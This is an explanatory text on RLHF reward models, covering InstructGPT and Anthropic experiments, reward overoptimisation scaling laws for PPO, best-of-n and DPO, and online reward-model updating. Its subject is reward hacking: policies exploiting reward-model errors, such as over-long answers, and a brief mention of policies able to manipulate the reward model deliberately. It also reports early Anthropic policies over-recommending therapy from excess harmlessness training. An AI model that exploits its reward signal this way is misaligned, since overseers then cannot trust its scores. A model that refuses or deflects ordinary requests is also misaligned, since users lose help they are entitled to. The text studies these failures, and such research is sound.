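According to Ouyang and colleagues, 175B reward models could reach a lower validation loss, which is the loss on comparisons kept out of training, so they might have predicted the labellers' choices better. But training at that size was less stable, and OpenAI needed the reward model both to score the policy's answers and to provide the starting parameters for the value model.

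The value model has to keep learning during PPO because the policy's answers change, and so do the rewards it must predict. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why an unstable reward model makes a poor starting point for it. A likely reason is that if a network's loss fluctuates on a fixed set of comparisons, it will fluctuate even more when the training targets keep changing.

These jumps affect the policy through the advantages. An answer that earns a reward of 2.0 when the prediction was 1.2 has an advantage of +0.8. If a bad update raises the prediction to 3.0, the same answer gets an advantage of −1.0 and PPO makes it less probable, even though its reward hasn't changed.

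The other objection to 175B reward and value models was the extra memory and computation they would need. With a 175B policy and reference model and 6B reward and value models, PPO's four networks have 362 billion parameters in total. Increasing the reward and value models to 175B would raise the total to 700 billion. With a 1.3B policy and reference model, the same change would raise it from about 15 billion to about 353 billion. The value model needs more memory and computation than the reward model because PPO trains it, and the updates require both.

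In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates (which control the size of each update) and led to policies that were just as strong. Using the same reward model for every policy also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to the 6B reward model, but training for more than one epoch, a full pass over the data, quickly made it overfit, and its validation loss clearly got worse. Shuffling the pairs caused overfitting for the same reason, because it also repeated data. If a labeller ranks nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so a single pass over the shuffled pairs can use it in eight separate updates. Since labellers disagree on about a quarter of pairs, a reward model that memorises its training labels also memorises many accidental choices.

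Validation loss was a much worse guide for the supervised models that OpenAI started from. It also began to rise after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues trained those models for 16 because the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving.

OpenAI also checked whether a 6B reward model had learned only the tastes of particular labellers. It divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell slightly, from 72.4% on labellers in the training groups to 69.6% on the others.

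OpenAI found most of its PPO settings on small policies. For the 1.3B and 6B policies, it tried learning rates from 2.55 to 25.5 millionths. When the training did not include ordinary pretraining text, every run above 8.05 millionths diverged. For the 175B policy, the team could try only two rates, 2.55 and 3.74 millionths, both well below that limit. A batch size of 512 got the best human ratings in tests on the 1.3B policy, so the team used it for all three sizes. A single weight for the pretraining text also worked at every size.

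The final 175B run with pretraining text took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. That is little for a single run, but the computation for a full search over settings would have added up quickly.

### Anthropic's test with held-out reward models

Bai and colleagues wanted to know how far a policy could train against a reward model before the score stopped reflecting human judgement. They call a reward model robust if it keeps agreeing with people on text unlike the text it was trained on. The best test is to save the policy at several points in training and ask people to compare the versions, but this is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to score the versions with held-out reward models, which the policy was not trained against.

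Each half of the split dataset contained about 70,000 comparisons. Each experiment used seven policy sizes and seven sizes of held-out reward model, giving 49 sets of scores.

Each reward model has its own arbitrary zero point, so the team subtracted each model's average score on several thousand separate samples before comparing the models.

In every run, the held-out reward model's score eventually fell behind the training reward model's score, which the team estimates happened after about 150,000 training samples. Suppose the policy has later gained 3 points on the training reward model but only 2 on the held-out one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 3-point gain implies that people would prefer the new answers to the old ones 95% of the time, while a 2-point gain implies 88%. The extra point comes from peculiarities of the training reward model. Later experiments fitted curves to the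 decline in quality that occurs if training continues.

Larger reward models distinguished good policies from poor ones more clearly. When the team plotted held-out scores against policy size at 200,000 samples, the line was steeper with a larger held-out reward model. The team also compared policies trained against the 52B reward model with policies trained against reward models of their own size. Those trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on a 52B reward model.

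The comparison somewhat favours the 52B models. A 52B held-out reward model probably shares more errors with another 52B model than with a 13M one, even if they were trained on different halves of the data. It may therefore score policies trained against a model of its own size too highly. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors make these experiments inconclusive. The answers were also short, at no more than 32 tokens.

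### Unstable runs and the 3B code model

Anthropic's smaller policies were less stable in training, which it attributed to comparison data that came almost entirely from 52B models. A 13M policy writes much clumsier text, and the reward models had few labels for text like that, so their scores for it are probably less reliable and the policy updates noisier.

A result on another dataset fits this explanation. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on public comparisons of summaries, performance changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, instead of improving steadily with size. A 6B model had written those summaries, and they suspect a connection. Testing this directly would require comparisons between answers from small models.

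The learning rate may also have contributed. Anthropic set it at 1% of the pretraining rate, and developers usually pretrain smaller models at higher rates. The small policies therefore probably took larger steps, in addition to receiving noisier rewards.

The explanation based on the data doesn't account well for a failure with code models. Bai and colleagues applied their ordinary RLHF, with almost no code among the prompts or comparisons, to models that had extra training on Python code. They could not get the 3B model to train stably and left it out of the results. They kept smaller code models, although the text from those models should have been even less familiar to the reward models. A single failure might just reflect an unlucky choice of settings. They write that they had little experience applying reinforcement learning to large language models and had made only basic searches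 over settings.

Small policies were also a poor guide to the effects of successful RLHF on large ones. On standard tests such as trivia and story completion, RLHF lowered the average scores of small models but raised those of the 13B and 52B models when the prompt contained no worked examples. Small models also got worse at programming tasks, while large ones got better. A team that tested only small models would have concluded that RLHF damages general ability, and Bai and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation. They add that the large models may have benefited from comparison data written by models of their own size.

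### Why the two companies' results are compatible

Anthropic's results suggest that larger reward models judge responses better, and so does the lower validation loss that OpenAI's 175B models could reach. OpenAI objected to the larger models because of their instability and the computing they required. Anthropic's experiments provide little evidence about either problem, because its largest reward model was less than a third of the size at which OpenAI had problems with stability. Anthropic also trained its reward models on comparisons drawn from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on the crowdworkers' choices, and this extra round may have made the last stage easier.

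The finding that 6B reward models led to equally strong policies looks harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. One reason it can be true is that accuracy improves very slowly with size. For helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\ln\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\ln\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the reward model and $D$ the number of comparisons (the paper writes "log", taken here as the natural logarithm). Going from 6B to 52B adds about 1.5 percentage points. Collecting 2.7 times as many comparisons would add the same amount. Five of Anthropic's seven sizes were also below 6B, so much of the improvement it saw may come from escaping very small reward models.

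A reward model's size matters more when the policy has moved far enough from its starting point to produce text that the reward model scores wrongly. OpenAI's KL coefficient, which sets the penalty for that movement, was 20 times Anthropic's. The two reward scales differ, so the coefficients are not directly comparable, but the penalty probably kept OpenAI's policies closer to text that a 6B model could score reliably. In OpenAI's tests, human ratings were best with a coefficient of 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with no penalty. Anthropic's weak penalty made its training depend more on the reward model's accuracy.

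The stability objection to large reward models applies only if the value model starts as a copy of the reward model. A team can avoid the problem by starting the value model from the supervised model instead, or by using GRPO, which has no value model. Scoring every answer with a large reward model would still take more compute than using a small one.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that reward rose nearly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy for much of each run. For example, a policy that had gained 1 point at a KL of 4 nats would have gained about 2 points at 16 nats.

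The reason is that a small change in the policy affects reward and KL differently. Let $\delta(y)$ be the change in the probability of answer $y$. The average reward changes by the sum of $\delta(y)\,r(y)$, so doubling every change doubles the gain. For the KL divergence, the terms proportional to $\delta$ cancel, because the changes in probability must add up to zero. What remains is approximately

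$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \frac{\delta(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Doubling every change therefore quadruples the KL, and the reward grows in proportion to its square root.

A policy might choose between a bad answer worth 0 and a good one worth 1, each with a probability of 50%. Raising the probability of the good answer to 60% increases the average reward by 0.1, at a KL divergence of 0.020 from the original policy. Raising it to 70% doubles the gain to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the KL to 0.082. At 80%, the gain is 0.3 and the KL is 0.193. The gain is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of the KL over this range, with the ratio between them falling by only 3% from 60% to 80%.

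The argument also requires that the initial policy is not already at a maximum of reward, where small changes in any direction would bring almost no gain. Bai and colleagues think this condition holds because the initial policy had not been trained for reward.

However, the changes over a whole answer are large. At a KL of 25 nats, the policy typically gives its answers billions of times the probability that the initial model would. Averaged over an answer of 128 tokens, this KL is about 0.2 nats per token, which is near the end of the range in the example above. The approximation is therefore more plausible for single tokens than for whole answers.

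Choosing the best of several answers from an untrained policy gives a similar curve. If a program samples $N$ answers and keeps the top $k$, the KL is about $\ln(N/k)$, so keeping the best of 64 gives a KL of about 4.2 nats. Bai and colleagues found the same kind of scaling in earlier work on summaries, and conjecture that RLHF may behave much like this selection early in training. It would then mostly make existing kinds of good answer more common, and new skills would appear only where the line bends.

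The straight lines might also help predict the reward a large policy would reach. When the team used the same reward models for policies of different sizes, the lines were roughly parallel. A developer could therefore measure the slope by training a small policy, which takes less compute, then score the large model before any RLHF and draw a line with the same slope from that score. Suppose the small policy gains 0.3 points for each unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the large one starts at 0.5. At a KL of 25 nats, the prediction for the large policy is 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.0 points.

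Bai and colleagues proposed this method without testing it on a new large run, and other researchers later tested predictions from small runs more directly. To use it, the developer must know what KL the large run will reach, and a small policy may be too unstable to give a clean slope. The method also predicts the reward model's score, which reflects human preference well only while the reward model is accurate.

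The researchers hoped that predictable curves would make unexpected behaviour easier to notice, because a run that departed from its curve would stand out. This would help detect some optimiser failures, but an average score can stay on its curve while an unwanted behaviour becomes more common.

### Why policies kept recommending therapy

Anthropic's early RLHF policies recommended therapy whenever users expressed any displeasure, because training had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The team measured this imbalance in a run where the policy and the reward model each had 52 billion parameters, so a large reward model did not prevent it.

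Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict strongly in the data. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons and varied the share that were about harmlessness from 0% to 100%. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, since a plain refusal usually loses a comparison about helpfulness but wins one about harmlessness.

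Larger reward models handled uneven mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data better. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13M reward model but by only 1.5% for the 52B one. They think larger models may be better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

A reward model can teach a policy only what its data contains, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. Anthropic wanted the policy to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with a request and perhaps persuading the person to drop it. The data contained few examples of this because the crowdworkers had picked the more harmful answers.

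Asking crowdworkers to choose the best answer instead does not fully solve the problem. The team had tried something close to this in an early version of the task, but some crowdworkers were confused by having to provoke the model into bad behaviour while also choosing its least harmful reply, and they made mistakes. A new round of data collection would have needed clearer instructions.

The team's partial fix was to include a larger share of ordinary requests among the training prompts. While training the final policy, the team measured how often it gave the better of two answers the higher probability. This rate didn't improve on harmlessness comparisons, and the team suspects that the large share of these helpfulness prompts was the reason.

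### Retraining the reward model every week

Refusals were one case of a more general shortage. The reward models' training data contained few very good answers of any kind, and the models became less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. Anthropic addressed this with *iterated online RLHF*. The team trained the best policy it could and had crowdworkers compare its answers. It added these comparisons to the existing data, trained new reward models on all the data, and trained new policies against those reward models. It repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness.

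In standard reinforcement learning, "online" usually means that one model keeps learning from its own experience. Anthropic instead retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points in each round.

RLHF also makes a policy's answers less varied, which could have left the new data too narrow. The team partly reduced this risk by giving crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and points in training.

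The final reward model rated the answers from online policies the best in the dataset. The new data was also harder to judge. The reward model's scores matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of pairs from the original models, 70% of pairs from models that picked the best of several answers (usually 16), and 67% of pairs from the online policies.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online policy to an earlier one trained without the online data. But the final policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled test. It trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the original models, and another on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 each from the original models, the models that picked the best of several answers, and the online policies. The team then trained a 52B policy against each reward model with identical settings.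 Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the reward model that used the mixture.

The test rules out the amount of data and the settings as the cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the online loop. A third of the mixture came from picking the best of several answers, which doesn't require repeated RLHF. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably got better during the project, so the later labels may have been more careful. The safest conclusion is that comparisons between better answers make a better reward model.

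Weekly retraining also didn't make the reward model's predictions accurate. Crowdworkers' ratings rose during the final online run, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Much of the difference came from the test conditions. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation written by other models, whereas in the crowdworkers' test the competing policies wrote every reply. This changed the conversations enough to lower the reward model's scores considerably.

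Adding up a long chain of score differences may also exaggerate the gain. If policy A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 points above C, the model predicts that A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 98% of the time. People may not prefer A to C that often. Errors in the reward model account for part of the remaining gap between predicted and actual win rates.

### Updating the reward model during a run

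A reward model can also change during a run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new human labels.

R2M uses the policy's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a language model calculates for each token to predict the next one. The R2M paper found that pairs of answers with similar hidden states also tended to get similar scores from a reward model. R2M therefore passes the hidden states from the policy's last layer to the reward model, where a small added module combines them with the reward model's own representation of the answer. At the start of training, the score depends only on the reward model's own representation, and the hidden states gain weight as training continues.

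After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring answer in each prompt's group as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and trains the reward model on this pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. Late in training, the answers in a group become so alike that their scores are almost equal, so a second part of the loss pushes the scores apart. R2M updates only the added module and the reward model's last layer, which keeps the extra computation small.

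Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8B Llama 3 policy from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the answers became about 8% shorter. A 3B Qwen2.5 policy improved from 21.9% to 24.8%, and a policy that summarised Reddit posts improved from 75.3% to 81.6%.

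Anthropic's method collected new human judgements, but R2M takes its labels from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model overrates a stock phrase, an answer containing it may be labelled as preferred, and the update then reinforces the error. Self-labelling without the policy's hidden states raised the Llama policy's win rate to 31.0% but lowered the summariser's to 66.9%.

The hidden states seem to add useful information. Replacing them with random noise lowered the Llama policy's win rate to 25.4%, below that of ordinary RLOO. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of labelled pairs also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after the Llama run. These results make it less likely that the reward model was only reinforcing its own mistakes.

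The training curves are harder to interpret. R2M's runs reached higher rewards and moved further from the reference model than ordinary runs. In the Fudan experiments, reward and KL both rose when training collapsed, but R2M's benchmark results improved. Reward is a weak sign of progress with R2M because the scorer changes during the run and part of its loss deliberately spreads the scores.

The dialogue runs were also fairly short, at 51,200 answers, about a third of the number at which the scores from Anthropic's two reward models began to diverge. The summarising runs are a better test of prolonged training because they used about a million answers, although none was longer than 50 tokens. R2M still did better in those runs.

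## How quality falls when a policy is trained too far against its reward model

Anthropic's held-out reward models showed when two scores began to diverge, but not how much better or worse the answers had become by a higher standard. To plot that, human judges would have to compare the policy's answers with those of its starting point at dozens of stages, for every reward model under study. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, which made it practical to measure the whole rise and fall in answer quality.

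Overoptimisation differs from overfitting. As Lambert explains, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns high scores on new prompts too, so testing it on fresh prompts with the same reward model would not reveal the problem.

### A reward model that stands in for people

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the 6B reward model from InstructGPT as their *gold evaluator*, treating its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team kept 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two even smaller models because these did barely better than chance.

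The team optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the small models' scores, and used the gold evaluator only to measure the results. It shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one point equals one standard deviation.

One question from the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The 1.2B policy wrote many answers, and a reward model with 12 million parameters picked the best. From 10 answers it picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge, although the gold score was only −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold evaluator thus scored the pothole above the sponge, the correct answer, so it makes mistakes too. Scores on single questions vary erratically,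 and the smooth curves below appear only in averages over many questions.

### Best-of-n sampling and its KL divergence

The team optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with *best-of-n sampling*, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers to each prompt without training the policy. A larger $n$ raises the chance that the reward model badly overrates at least one of the answers.

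Best-of-n changes which answers come out, so it has a KL divergence from the original policy even though the parameters stay the same. Let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

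$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best answer. The best of 147 answers has a KL of 4.99 − 0.99 = 4.0 nats. For large $n$, the formula gives about 1 nat less than the rougher estimate of $\ln n$.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. The derivation assumes that the policy almost never writes the same answer twice. If a policy has only two possible answers, each with 50% probability, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one. The true KL then never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely answer. For 147 samples and a most likely answer with a probability of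 one in a million, that is 0.04 nats, so the formula works well for long, varied answers, but it can be far off for questions with one-word answers.

### The two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain over the starting policy followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

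$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The team fitted $a$ and $b$ to the measurements separately for each method. The $a$ term describes steady improvement, and the $b$ term describes the loss that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and the gain there is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$. Setting this to zero gives $\ln d = a/b - 1$, so the peak is at

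$$d = e^{a/b-1}$$

and the gain there is $b$ times this distance.

The following example uses invented values of $a$ and $b$, not values from the experiments:

| | Best-of-n, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, with a = 1 and b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 10.3 |
| KL at the peak | 4 nats (about 147 samples) | 106 nats |
| Gold gain at the peak | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Gain at half that distance | 0.75 | 2.6 |
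| Gain at twice that distance | 0 | 1.9 |

In both columns, stopping at half the best distance loses much less of the peak gain than continuing to twice the best distance. For reinforcement learning the losses are 15% and 39%, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore stop early. In Gao's runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and reaching twice the distance took about twice the training.

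Where the reinforcement learning curve peaks is very sensitive to $b$. If $b$ were 0.33 instead of 0.3, the peak would move from 106 nats to 58. But the curve is flat near its top, so a developer who stopped at 58 nats when the true peak was at 106 would lose only about 4% of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite. They tried replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$, which removes the flaw, but this version extrapolated substantially worse.

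The team could not find a satisfactory formula for the small reward models' own scores. The scores rose roughly linearly with $d$, as in Anthropic's runs, but a fitted line predicted them poorly at larger distances. This matters because developers normally see only these scores.

The KL values of the two methods are not comparable. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Best-of-n only selects among answers from the original policy, while each PPO update builds on the previous one, and some of the changes affect neither score. When the team plotted gold scores against the small reward model's scores instead of against KL, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in the reward model's score for the same gold gain, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

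### Reward model size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Increasing the *reward model size* raised gold scores smoothly in tests with a 1.2B policy and 90,000 comparisons, and $b$ fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every size. In the invented example, a larger reward model that lowered $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 would let the policy reach a distance of 20.1, rather than 10.3, before quality began to fall, and would raise the gain at the peak from 3.1 to 5.0.

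*More comparisons* also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models needed almost as many comparisons to improve on this, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons did substantially better. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data.

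*Policy size* mattered less than the team expected. The 6B policy started with better answers than the 1.2B one and gained less from optimisation. The KL at which they peaked and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score were almost the same for both, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also varies policy size, but with a different kind of reward model.

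At any given KL, runs with a KL penalty had a higher score from the small reward model than runs without one, but no higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller KL, which had the same effect on quality as stopping early. Lambert's textbook states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, but these runs don't support that. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

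Even if the penalty works only by limiting distance, it can still be useful. A developer without a gold evaluator can't see the peak, and a penalty makes a long run less likely to go far past it. The Fudan runs are consistent with this, since they stayed stable for longer with a penalty.

### Why the gold score falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the reward model would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, an answer that the reward model scores 1 point above average is expected to have a gold score 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points above average. The other 0.2 points are noise, but a higher reward model score always means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues link this shortfall to $a$, since it makes the gold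 score rise more slowly than the reward model's score from the start.

They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps or even does harm. This loss grows with distance and corresponds to $b$. The OpenAI team had seen the same thing in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

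Training against a flawed reward model doesn't always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by its scores can't make the answers systematically worse. Quality falls only if the reward model's errors favour answers that optimisation can reach, so *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, overstates the case when it calls the eventual decline "a structural guarantee".

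If quality falls because the policy's answers become unfamiliar to the reward model, retraining that model on comparisons of the latest answers, as Anthropic did, should postpone the fall. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and the distances add up, dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gold score. In the invented example, five rounds would add 5.0 points to the 3.1 gained in one. This estimate is probably far too optimistic, because it gives every round the same gain. According to the same survey, Wolf and colleagues later found in experiments that retraining the reward model slows overoptimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

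### What a simulated gold standard leaves out

The gold evaluator labels consistently, while human labellers often disagree. It also has the same architecture as the small reward models and comes from the same family of pretrained models, so the gold evaluator and the reward models may share errors that the experiment can't detect.

A policy can also overoptimise against the human labellers' own mistakes, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as the main thing their experiment does not capture. They also expected their formulas might fail for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, which theirs were not. Almost all the experiments used the InstructGPT set-up, although the team saw similar-looking curves in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser.

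For these reasons, a developer can't use the fitted numbers to decide when to stop a real run. That would require fitting $a$ and $b$ to human preferences, which would take many human judgements at different stages of training. The shape of the curve and the direction in which each factor moves it are more likely to carry over to real runs.

### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also overoptimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. IPO trains towards a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough.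 They tried seven values of the KL coefficient $\beta$ for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 took the place of a gold evaluator and compared the policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

With all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak constraint on KL did best after only a quarter of one pass over the data and then got worse, so a developer who saved only the final model would have missed the best one.

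The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula with an added constant, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm the hump and the usefulness of $d$, but they can't show which of Gao's two formulas describes DPO. A win rate also can't exceed 100%, so its curve has to bend at the top regardless of the reward.

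Policy size mattered much more than in Gao's experiments. The 1B policy reached much higher KL at the same settings and began to overoptimise almost at once, while the 6.9B policy was less prone to it and showed little or none with IPO. A likely reason is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better reward model, and larger reward models reduced overoptimisation in Gao's experiments.

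In DPO, quality falls because the labelled pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The data contain only two labels, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally probable, so it is equally low for a policy that gives each of them 50% and for one that gives each a tiny equal share and puts almost everything on C, which nobody has judged.

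To check that this can happen in training, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. The probability of both sequences fell, and the network gave substantial probability to some sequences outside the data. PPO can also drift towards unfamiliar answers, but unlike plain DPO, it samples them during training, so the reward model can score them.

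The usual training measurements, the loss and the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly, were only weakly related to the quality of its summaries, so they gave little warning of the decline. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so the policies must have been exploiting more than length.

### The 2026 law for the amount of preference data

Gao's experiments gave no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

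$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

They derived it from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent gold score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $m$ such draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean, which is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 draws and 4.3 for 10,000. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers. If a fraction $p$ of them is relevant to a given prompt, the labels can help the policy choose among about $2pM$ answers, and the gain can't exceed

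$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$$

The KL budget sets its own limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, because $K$ nats let the policy pick roughly the best of $e^K$ answers. The smaller limit decides the outcome, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the labels, and a larger one lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

As an invented example, suppose there are 90,000 comparisons, of which 1% are relevant to each prompt. The data then support a KL of about 7.5 nats and a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the KL to 9.8 nats, but would raise the maximum gain by only 14%, to 4.4 standard deviations. In best-of-n sampling, the extra 2.3 nats correspond to ten times as many samples, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

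The gold evaluator was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Gao's. The team trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the gold evaluator's labels, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each reward model, the team found the number of samples at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score, and checked how this peak depended on $M$.

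With the 0.6B reward models, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ is stronger with the 1.7B and 4B reward models, where it fitted significantly better than the alternatives when the labels had no noise. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fits for the 0.6B and 1.7B reward models dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and $\ln M$ fitted slightly better at 0.6B.

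The choice between the two curves matters only beyond the range of the experiments. If both pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then from 300,000 to 30 million the curve with the square root rises by a further 59% of the gain over that first range, and the curve without it by 74%.

Each fit uses only ten reward models. The team increased $M$ by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results may therefore partly reflect the benefit of more varied prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

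The new law differs from Gao's in three ways. It relates the best KL directly to the number of comparisons, while $a$ and $b$ in Gao's formulas must be refitted for each dataset. It has no term for reward model size, because its limit holds for any method of learning from the labels, although size can still affect how close a real reward model comes to that limit. It also predicts that the achievable gain levels off past the recommended budget instead of falling, because the theory assumes an ideal reward model that makes the best possible estimate from its data and so, on average, doesn't overrate the answers it selects. The new law can therefore suggest where to stop, but only Gao's formulas describe how quality falls beyond that point.

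Aouad and colleagues' KL budget can't apply directly to PPO. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support only about 13 nats of KL. PPO runs often use several times as much without ill effects, because much of their KL doesn't go into choosing better answers. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They tested an idealised version of reinforcement learning that only reweighted answers the original policy had already written. They used no human labels either, and they name training a policy and using human labels as next steps.

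### Falls and plateaus in 2026 training runs

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training runs in which the reward came from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Rubrics therefore don't prevent overoptimisation, at least when the test questions differ from the training questions, as they did in these runs.

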